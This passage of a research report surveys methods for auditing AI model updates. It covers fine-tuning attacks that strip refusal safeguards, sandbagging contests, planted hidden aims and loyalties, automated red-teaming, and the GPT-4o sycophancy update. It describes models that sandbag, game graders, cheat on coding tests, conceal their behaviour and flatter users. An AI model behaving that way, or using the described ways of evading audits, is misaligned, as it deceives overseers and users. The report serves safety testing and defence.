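The 65 versions are weaker evidence than 65 unrelated models would be, because they share one original model and most are successive checkpoints of the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine ready-made models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation. Success at restoring scores on one biology test was a poor predictor of performance on a different biology test from the institute, so a tester can't assume one data set covers a whole field.

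### How much training safeguards withstand

Fine-tuning usually undoes safeguards quickly. Che and colleagues found that a single training step could restore more than 25 points on the biology test for six of the eight unlearning methods. They reported that 16 or fewer steps were enough to undo the best methods, although some of their runs lasted up to 50 steps.

Developers of defences against hostile fine-tuning often claim that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, according to a review cited in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026). When outside teams attacked the same kinds of defences, the best held for only several hundred steps. Much of the difference could come from the choice of training settings, since a defence that works at one learning rate may fail at another.

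Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for the settings that worked best against each model. They tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, eight of them forms of fine-tuning, with 40 trials for each combination. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full, specific and convincing answer. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without that condition, the search could choose settings that broke the model. For example, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model stopped refusing, but its general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.

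For each of the 21 models, including five with special defences, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Larger size did not protect a model. Under the same attack, the score reached 0.83 for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 0.93 for one with 70 billion. Defences helped against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence, called Booster, it cut a Qwen model's score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. They tuned two defences this way, and under the full attack the score still reached at least 0.82 with either one.

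These results are bad news for developers who release weights, but they also limit what an approver can learn from long hostile training. The models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special defence all ended between 0.86 and 0.90. Two versions may both finish at 0.88, one after 5 steps and the other after 500, so the final score can hide the difference the test was meant to find.

### Training less to see more

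A tester can keep the versions distinguishable by restricting the training. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) updated only a random fraction of the weights available for training. They planted a different hidden behaviour in each of five copies of a Qwen model. For instance, one copy left out warnings about obvious dangers only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Five control copies behaved properly in every setting.

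Ten prompt-based attacks, each with 100 answers per model, brought out the behaviours at indistinguishable rates in the planted copies and the controls. Kane and colleagues then trained every copy on 450 blatant examples of the relevant behaviour, without the triggering instructions, and updated only 5% of the weights. In all five pairs, the planted copy took up the behaviour more strongly than its control. For most behaviours, the gap was widest when they trained between 3% and 10% of the weights. Training too few weights taught neither copy anything, and training all of them taught both the behaviour fully.

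The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it had no way to run it. An earlier search through huge numbers of prompts had found this behaviour, but had found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model towards each of the three behaviours, then divided its score after training only some of the available weights by its score after training all of them. With 5% of the weights, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

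The tester has to choose a behaviour to train on, but it doesn't need to match the hidden behaviour exactly. In a further experiment, a model with a hidden hostility to AI regulation learned faster than its control from examples that dismissed a company's internal safety checks. The method distinguished all seven models with hidden behaviours in that experiment from the original. Kane and colleagues had selected the seven because their hidden behaviours were clear, so the method might miss a vaguer tendency. When they compared the five models in their first experiment with one another, none learned laziness readily, including the one with laziness planted in it. They haven't yet tested the method against rival methods in a realistic audit.

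### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Any capable model will learn a new skill if it trains for long enough, so a model that answers dangerous questions after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning may have learned the answers from the tester's training data. Its score before fine-tuning doesn't show whether it already knew them, because a model that hides an ability and one that lacks it can have the same starting score.

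Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the training had to put in. A model that gives the correct answer a probability *p* has a loss of log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 2 bits for a blind guess among four options and close to 0 for a confident correct answer. The tester records the loss on each new example just before the model trains on it, and subtracts the finished model's average loss on fresh questions:

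EDL = Σ (loss on example *i* before training on it − final test loss).

Suppose two models both start by guessing among four options and finish with a loss of 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. One improves steadily over the first 20 examples and the other over the first 800. Their excess description lengths are about 19 and 760 bits. The first model already had the skill and needed little training to use it, while the second had to learn most of the skill during training.

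This explains why very little data can reveal an ability. If a model already has several ways of handling a question, one example may show it which to use. In a contest over sandbagging, a single correct demonstration was enough to bring out hidden ability. Donoway and colleagues also describe a causal test in which researchers first taught models a related skill. Later training on the target task then looked like revealing an ability rather than teaching one, and the information thresholds that separate the two fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

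The measure can mislead when comparing two versions, because models quickly learn to write "The answer is B" in the expected form. This shows up as rapid learning even if they know none of the answers. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. They also show that the measure depends on the training procedure, so the comparison is fair only if both versions go through the same one.

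Another way to avoid teaching the answers is to train without them. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward, but they gave the rewards at random. A model from late in the first stage of training, which began at 2.5% on simple arithmetic problems, gained an average of 79.5 points when correct answers earned the reward and only 4.3 with random rewards. A slightly later version began at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards, so it evidently had more ability ready for use.

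Che and colleagues' results provide similar evidence. The single training step that restored much of the biology score used papers without the hazardous content, so it can't have taught the models most of what they then got right.

### When harmless versions learn at different speeds

A model can learn a skill quickly even if its developer never suppressed that skill. Mao and colleagues compared two snapshots from the same training run of the open model OLMo, both of which scored 3.5% on arithmetic. They then gave both the same further training, which rewarded correct answers. In its best run, the earlier snapshot reached 8.5%, while the later one reached 55%. Neither had a suppressed skill, and the later one was easier to teach because of the ordinary training it had received since the earlier snapshot.

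Partial knowledge has the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), models learned codes for medical terms more accurately when they already had some latent knowledge of them, and a term could be latent in one model and unknown to another. An updated model trained on a few more medical textbooks could therefore look suspicious when tested on a medical data set.

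Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, has no consistent effect on how harmful a model's answers are after tampering. Hossain and colleagues found that post-trained Qwen3 models generally gave less harmful answers. At 4 billion weights, the average harmfulness score under hostile attacks was 0.76 for the chatbot and 0.84 for the plain text predictor. In the Llama 3 family, the chatbots scored higher than the text predictors despite refusing about as often, apparently because they wrote better answers. An approver who saw such a rise after an update might conclude that the model's safeguards had weakened, when only its writing had improved.

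Chance can also produce large gaps. In Mao and colleagues' experiment with random rewards, the later version's average gain came from four of its eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four gained little or nothing. If a version improves sharply in half of its runs, two identical copies trained once each will differ widely half the time. Chance can affect models long before fine-tuning, too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes models of the same size that either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending only on the random numbers at the start of training.

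### Making the comparison fair

Both versions need to be trained on the same examples in the same order, for the same number of steps, and with the same share of weights open to change. A single fixed learning rate can still favour one version, so it is better to try an equal number of settings on each and compare the best results, as Lee and colleagues did. The number should be equal because the best of 40 trials tends to beat the best of 10 even when the models are identical.

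Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds. With three runs each, all of the updated model's scores will beat all of the reference model's by chance once in 20 times, which is the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Three runs each is therefore the minimum for meeting that standard, and it is enough only if the two sets of scores don't overlap. The training prompts need as much care as the seeds. In one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, training with random rewards raised a model's score from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompts were meaningless tokens with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, the score never rose above 23%.

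To separate a dangerous ability from a general talent for learning, the tester can train both versions on a harmless skill of similar difficulty and subtract:

specific gap = (U − R on the target skill) − (U − R on the harmless skill),

where U and R are the updated and reference models' scores after training. If the updated model leads by 60% to 40% on the target skill and by 55% to 40% on the harmless one, only 5 of the 20 points are specific to the target. Kane and colleagues used a simpler version of this control when they trained Gemma, a Google model known to express distress in long conversations, to do so openly. They also trained it to answer in Greek and to mention birds in almost every sentence. It took to distress with fewer trainable weights than either of the others, so it wasn't merely quick to learn anything.

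Even with these controls, comparing an update with its predecessor will miss an ability hidden in both, because both will relearn it quickly and so the test will show no difference. Comparing the update with a third model known to lack the ability, like Lee and colleagues' oracle, would solve this, but few developers will train a second large model from scratch for that purpose. Kane and colleagues instead used other companies' models of about the same size that had never shown the behaviour. This is much cheaper, but those models also differ from the update in design and training data, and either difference could explain why they learn more slowly.

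## Blinded audits of models with planted behaviour

Researchers who test for a change they made know what they are looking for, and that knowledge can influence their choice of prompts, settings and thresholds. A blinded audit prevents this. A red team trains a set of models, some or all of which have a hidden trait, and a blue team has to work out which models have the trait, or what the trait is. The organisers know the answers, so they can score the blue team's verdicts. They can also change what the blue team may use while keeping the models the same, so these audits come closest to comparing the levels of test directly.

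### The sandbagging contest

*Sandbagging* means performing below one's true ability on a test. An approver could easily mistake a dangerous update that sandbags for a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

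Each team had three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose the test tasks, which ranged from science questions to hacking challenges. Two of the models sandbagged, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on the hacking challenges. Both had learned to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a secret signal. With the signal, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task, to prove it still had the ability. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were harmless. To draw suspicion, the red team gave Baobab and Maple odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of a calculation.

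To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to each harmless model. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes that score activations for signs of deception. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The referee didn't reveal the first results until the second phase was over.

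| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly classified one of five models in the first phase and two of five in the second. Coin tosses would produce a score as low as the first about 19% of the time and as low as the second half the time, so neither result differs reliably from guessing. The probabilities the team reported are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded extreme answers.

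Prompting misled the blue team most. The team ran the tests with many different system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for suspicious jumps in score. But harmless models also improved with some of these prompts, sometimes by more than Cedar did. Transcripts didn't help with Cedar either, because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. In its first report, the blue team said it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

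Yew was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing but made it look larger. The blue team had the same small Llama as a trusted reference, but still gave Yew a 95% probability of sandbagging because it expected more from a model of that apparent size. Any of the low-compute statistical tests for comparing two models' outputs should have shown that the two were the same, but the rules prohibited the blue team from trying to identify the original model behind each entry.

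The probes did better. They gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, and no other model scored high so consistently. But they also reacted to Baobab's habit of using double negatives, and one probe for Oak gave readings that nobody could interpret. The blue team couldn't tell which readings to trust, so it made little use of them.

In an earlier practice round, the blue team had 40 person-hours and used only transcripts and prompting. It caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no harmless models. The sandbaggers in that round sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the harmless models had no distracting habits. The success of a text-only audit therefore depends heavily on how hard someone has tried to defeat it.

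### Restoring a hidden ability

Training Cedar led the blue team to change its mind about the model. For each task, the team repeatedly trained Cedar on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem and kept the checkpoint with the largest gain. Cedar then scored higher than it had with the secret signal.

The same method would have exposed Oak. After the contest, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one solved hacking challenge, and its score rose by 35 points. During the contest, the blue team had no time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, so it trained Oak on reasoning and coding problems instead and saw no improvement on the hacking challenges. The extra access led the team to change a correct verdict to a wrong one, lowering its probability that Oak had planted behaviour from 93% to 49%.

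Cedar was easier to catch because it sandbagged on many kinds of task. Training it on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. A model that hides a single skill may improve only when the tester trains it on that skill, so an approver worried about hacking needs a demonstration of hacking to train the model on.

Harmless models also improved with training. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Keeping the best checkpoint probably inflated all these gains. The size of a gain also doesn't reliably show how much a model was hiding. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking challenges with training, but the secret signal raised its score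 by only 13.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. If the approver only wants to know how dangerous an update could be, removing it is enough, regardless of what lowered the score. Detection matters if the approver also wants to know whether something went wrong in the model's training.

The red team trained its sandbaggers to respond to a simple signal, which may have made their abilities unusually easy to restore. A model that works out for itself when to sandbag might resist training meant to restore its abilities, or it might reveal the plan in its written reasoning. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct answer to demonstrate. The evidence is also narrow, because both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model and only one blue team took part.

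After learning which models were sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues tried other methods, including fuzzing, which adds random noise to a model's weights to try to disrupt any sandbagging. The best score at any noise level was on average 9.4% above the starting score on tasks where a model sandbagged, and 3.8% above it on tasks where it performed well. This difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model.

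### Finding a hidden aim

Earlier in 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an audit in which the blue teams didn't know what kind of fault to look for. The model's aim was to earn high marks from the automated graders used in training, and it had learned to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to separate the effects of access and skill, and no team can repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

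An AI agent, a language model that can use tools and plan its own steps, can start each audit afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun of this audit with an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools to examine its activations. In one run, the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model.

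A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% each would succeed about as often, if someone could always recognise the right answer among them.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to success, which supports giving auditors more than chat access to the model. However, Anthropic had also used the audited model to develop the agent, so the agent's success rates may be too high.

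### How automated red-teaming searches

Agents can also search for problems through conversation alone. The first version of Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a free tool for this purpose, brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse in tests of 14 models. A Petri test has three steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to set up. For example, the model under test might receive private information that could clear someone of blame.
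2. An auditor model turns the instruction into a conversation. It plays the user, simulates the results of any tools, and chooses each message after reading the last response.
3. A judge model reads the conversation and scores it for traits such as deceiving the user.

Anthropic has included Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The tests in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seed instructions, two auditor models and three judges, which produced 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores for each model.

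Models often recognise these conversations as tests. Version 2.0 of Petri therefore checks each auditor message for realism and asks for a rewrite if it looks implausible. Together with more realistic seed instructions, this cut the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test by a median of 47.3%. But it also made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models seemed to miss them. An approver comparing an old and a new model needs to run the same version of Petri on both. Even then, one model may recognise tests more often than the other. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, mentioned being tested more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

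*CART* (2026) compares adaptive red-teaming with replaying the starting prompts. The adaptive search found more failures in every model that had a baseline. The difference was largest in tests of agents, where the harm may be in a command or a changed file rather than in the final answer. CART writes new prompts to follow up on weaknesses, whereas Hasan's method, which gained nothing, could only choose prompts from an existing pool.

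Adaptive searches make versions harder to compare because the old and new models are tested on different conversations. If the search finds 20 failures in one and 30 in the other, the difference may be due to luck in the search. An approver can check this by testing both versions on the prompts that caused either one to fail.

Audits have had mixed results in finding planted behaviours. The red-teaming agent Anthropic built for its Claude 4 assessment found 7 of 10, although a person still had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Petri and other text-only methods missed a planted loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured.

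### Thirteen sets of tools on the same models

Sheshadri and colleagues provide the largest comparison of auditing tools. They planted 14 behaviours in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in two ways, either from example conversations or from documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave them 56 models.

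The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It kept a research log and a list of possible behaviours, and revised the list as it tested them. After producing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. The table gives some of the overall results.

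| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Text | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri | Text | 30.9% |
| Text completion with a helper | Text, with control of the format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | Text, with control of the format | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | Text, with control of the format | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

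In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer. The "helper" is another model that generates many varied prompts for the agent. These three tools performed best, and none needed access to the model's internals, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them.

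User sampling worked particularly well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the model wrote the user's messages, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated researchers from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the tools that used activations helped.

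Activations were useful for finding some other behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found one model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable features, revealed features for topics such as AI governance and raised the total to 8. An activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But text completion and prefilling, each with a helper, did slightly better, with 15.

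How the models were trained mattered as much as the tools. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. For the first group, the five tools that used activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the second, they lowered it by 3.8 points, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

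These success rates aren't distinguishing advantages, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent never had the chance to accuse a harmless one. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier than in a real audit, where someone would have to investigate each guess.

### Why extra access can fail to help

The agent did worse with some tools than without them, which would not happen to an ideal tester. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent achieves with it. They found three main causes of this gap.

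Agents often failed to use good tools effectively. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available without a helper, they never tried it. With prefilling, they often started the answer with words the model would probably have used anyway. The helper made a large difference because it used these tools for the agents, although it gave them no extra access to the model.

Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent about a third as many prompts of their own, and half of those agents used their prompts to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found the behaviour that put animal welfare ahead of helping users in 37, down from 60. Steering was worse because it often made models claim faults they didn't have.

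Agents also missed the meaning of good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more cheerful during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this accurately, but the agents mistook the cheerfulness for flattery.

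People had similar trouble in the sandbagging contest. The probes' warning about Cedar was correct, but the blue team didn't trust it, and the team didn't have enough time for the fine-tuning test that would have exposed Oak. A rule that only requires giving auditors access to activations or fine-tuning may achieve very little, because auditors also need working tools, practice on models with known answers, and enough time to follow up the results.

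Stronger agents than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues chose it, may make better use of the same tools, but they haven't always done so. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading activations, and none of them improved its predictions about two other models. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. Claude Fable 5 then spent a night refining the instructions and settings, also without success.

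### Planted and natural behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, a Gemma model gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameter names apparently caused the mistake, because it appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. When the change did alter the behaviour, one tool's descriptions explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases. All three tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier work, but that task is different. An auditor searching for an unknown trait may need only a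 hint about where to look, while Opus 4.8 already had the transcript and needed to know the cause.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) used seven training methods to plant behaviours such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that all versions showed a given behaviour about equally often, but the success of four tools for reading activations still varied greatly between versions.

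The most realistic method mixed the planted behaviour into the data for one of the model's normal training stages, which is closer to how developers ordinarily update models. The behaviour was often harder to find in these models than in those that learned it in a separate step afterwards. When Szablewski and colleagues used the planted models' answers to train fresh models from a different family, the behaviour usually became much harder still to find. The models had only about a billion weights, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour and the tool, so there is no simple way to correct the success rates from other audits.

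Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. On a test of general conversation, these models scored 85.7% as well as the original model. Some could no longer explain a decision, because they had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no". An auditor could not then gather evidence in the simplest way, by asking the model for its reasons.

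Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, which restored much of their general ability. The models that recovered most tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into tokens. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, where the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). They therefore recommend checking that a planted model still converses and reasons like the original before using it to judge an auditing tool.

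### Auditors with both versions

The blue team in the sandbagging contest could not compare a suspect model with the model it came from, and none of AuditBench's tools makes that comparison either. Someone reviewing an update, however, has both versions and can compare them. With the original Llama model, the blue team would probably have seen that Cedar's scores had fallen on many tasks at once.

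The comparison would be less useful if the updated model had a hidden new ability, because its scores could match the old version's until training on a demonstration, or some other test, revealed it.

Automated comparison works well for changes that appear in ordinary answers. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) send the same prompts to both versions and then, as in Kempf and colleagues' method, use a language model to describe how the answers differ. Pope and colleagues add a blinded check, in which a second language model receives the description and a new answer from one of the versions, and scores which version the answer fits better. They keep a description only if these scores reliably separate the two versions after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

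To test the method, the researchers instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a personality, such as a set of political views. They tested 36 personalities, with four runs each. In every run, at least one description matched the planted personality, even though the prompts came from unrelated topics. The average AUC was 0.94, so the second model usually ranked the two versions' answers correctly.

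Real changes produced weaker signals. When Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on another model's written reasoning, 108 of 135 descriptions passed the check on one set of prompts, with an average AUC of 0.74. For a version with a few edited facts, only about 41 passed, with an average AUC of 0.63. The method also depends on prompts that bring out the change, and an attacker can design a change that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

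Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can remove a model's safeguards using training examples that each look harmless. The model may then behave well until someone phrases a request in a particular way. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested an agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, against such attacks. The agent could be given access to the original and fine-tuned models and the training data, and it scored each update's risk from 0 to 10.

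Egler and colleagues tested eight harmful updates and five harmless ones, auditing each update 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how many audits of harmful updates raised an alarm at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| What the agent could use | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Both of these | 20.3% |
| Both, plus a summary of all the data | 43.7% |
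| Both, plus a safety test it could adapt to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| Both, plus the summary and the adaptable test | 4.2% |
| All of these, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Questioning both models gave the agent an advantage of only 0.004, because it didn't know how to trigger the harmful behaviour. The training data often contained the clue the agent needed. With all the tools, its advantage rose to 0.55, and it detected every kind of attack at least some of the time.

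The drop to 4.2% is less dramatic than it looks. Each set of tools had 100 audits of harmless updates, so a false-alarm rate of 1% allows only one false alarm. One or two unusually high scores for harmless updates could raise the alarm threshold enough to exclude most of the correct detections. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the same set of tools detected 59.5%, about as many as the full set.

Some of the false alarms were also partly justified. One update, which taught the model a less common language, made it answer some dangerous requests that the original would have refused, although the answers weren't very useful. Egler and colleagues counted the update as harmless because nobody had intended this effect, but someone deciding whether to approve the update would want to know about it.

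Pooling several audits helped more than adding tools. A single agent that could only inspect the training data and question both models detected 5.6% of the harmful updates when it was allowed no false alarms. Egler and colleagues then had ten agents audit each update separately, and another agent read their reports and could investigate further. With the same access, the detection rate rose to 49.4%.

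## Changes caught and missed in deployed models

Outsiders can show that a live service's answers have shifted, but unlike the organisers of a blinded audit, they have no record of whether the model changed. Usually only the provider knows, and providers rarely say. The best evidence on which changes ordinary checks miss therefore comes from companies' accounts of their own failures.

### What outside monitors found

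In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used Model Equality Testing, their statistical comparison of two sets of answers, on 31 endpoints at nine companies. An endpoint is the address through which customers reach one model at one provider, and each of these offered one of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the originals. They accepted either a 32-bit or a 16-bit copy as faithful, so they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both. The tests cost less than a dollar each and flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all four at Perplexity and three at Amazon.

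The count depended on the prompts. Three of the 11 endpoints passed on Wikipedia snippets but failed on coding problems or chat requests. Gao and colleagues tried those two kinds of prompts only on the smaller models, so some of the larger models might have failed on them too.

A failed test doesn't prove that the provider used different weights. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were also less varied. When asked to continue a passage about a book, it gave the same publisher and year in all three samples the researchers printed. A lower temperature could have that effect without any change to the weights, although the researchers had requested temperature 1.

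A pass is weak evidence too. Together AI disclosed that it stored some weights at reduced precision, yet all four of its endpoints passed. Either those endpoints didn't use the reduced weights or the test missed them. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclose this and say they shared no results with any provider before publication.)

Their audit compared each endpoint with the original model at roughly one point in time. Catching later changes requires repeated tests, which used to be expensive. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their method, log-probability tracking, is cheap enough to run every hour. In 2025 they ran it for more than four months on 189 endpoints at ten providers and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.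 That is about one change per endpoint every 14 months.

All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

In a later monitoring run, Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT, their text-only test based on border inputs. They searched 93 endpoints for border inputs, found at least one on 53, and tested those 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. Eight endpoints showed a persistent change, meaning their answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. Together AI's public changelog explains one of the eight. On January 29, 2026, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-weight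 Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Two of the other changes, both to DeepSeek-V3 at other providers, may reflect a similar replacement.

The two runs produced 45 suspected changes, and a provider's public record directly explains one of them. Most were probably harmless. At one provider, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts numbers to text. But nobody tested whether any of the changes made a model less safe, and neither method could show that.

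The number of missed changes is unknown. In the 2025 run, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if the reading rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed many small ones. The B3IT run did not monitor the 40 endpoints without suitable prompts. Providers can also make monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive. These outsiders could not read activations and did not use fine-tuning, so their results don't compare the lower and higher levels of test on deployed models.

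### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the problem was missed before release.

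The update's results on OpenAI's fixed test sets, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

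Some expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the A/B results and launched the update.

The testers, who were using adaptive querying, noticed something that the fixed test sets didn't detect. This is only one point in favour of adaptive querying, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had the same feeling about harmless updates.

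The A/B test detected a difference between the versions, but it failed as a safety check because OpenAI took the difference for an improvement. The update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also count thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would tend to do well on them. This made them a poor check on that part of the training.

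OpenAI had also tested each change in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. An approver who relies on tests of the individual changes could miss a problem that appears only when they are combined.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, and now says there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It hadn't proactively announced this update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

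### Faults outside the weights

In August and September 2025, many of Anthropic's customers got worse answers from models that the company hadn't updated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to three faults in the systems that run Claude:

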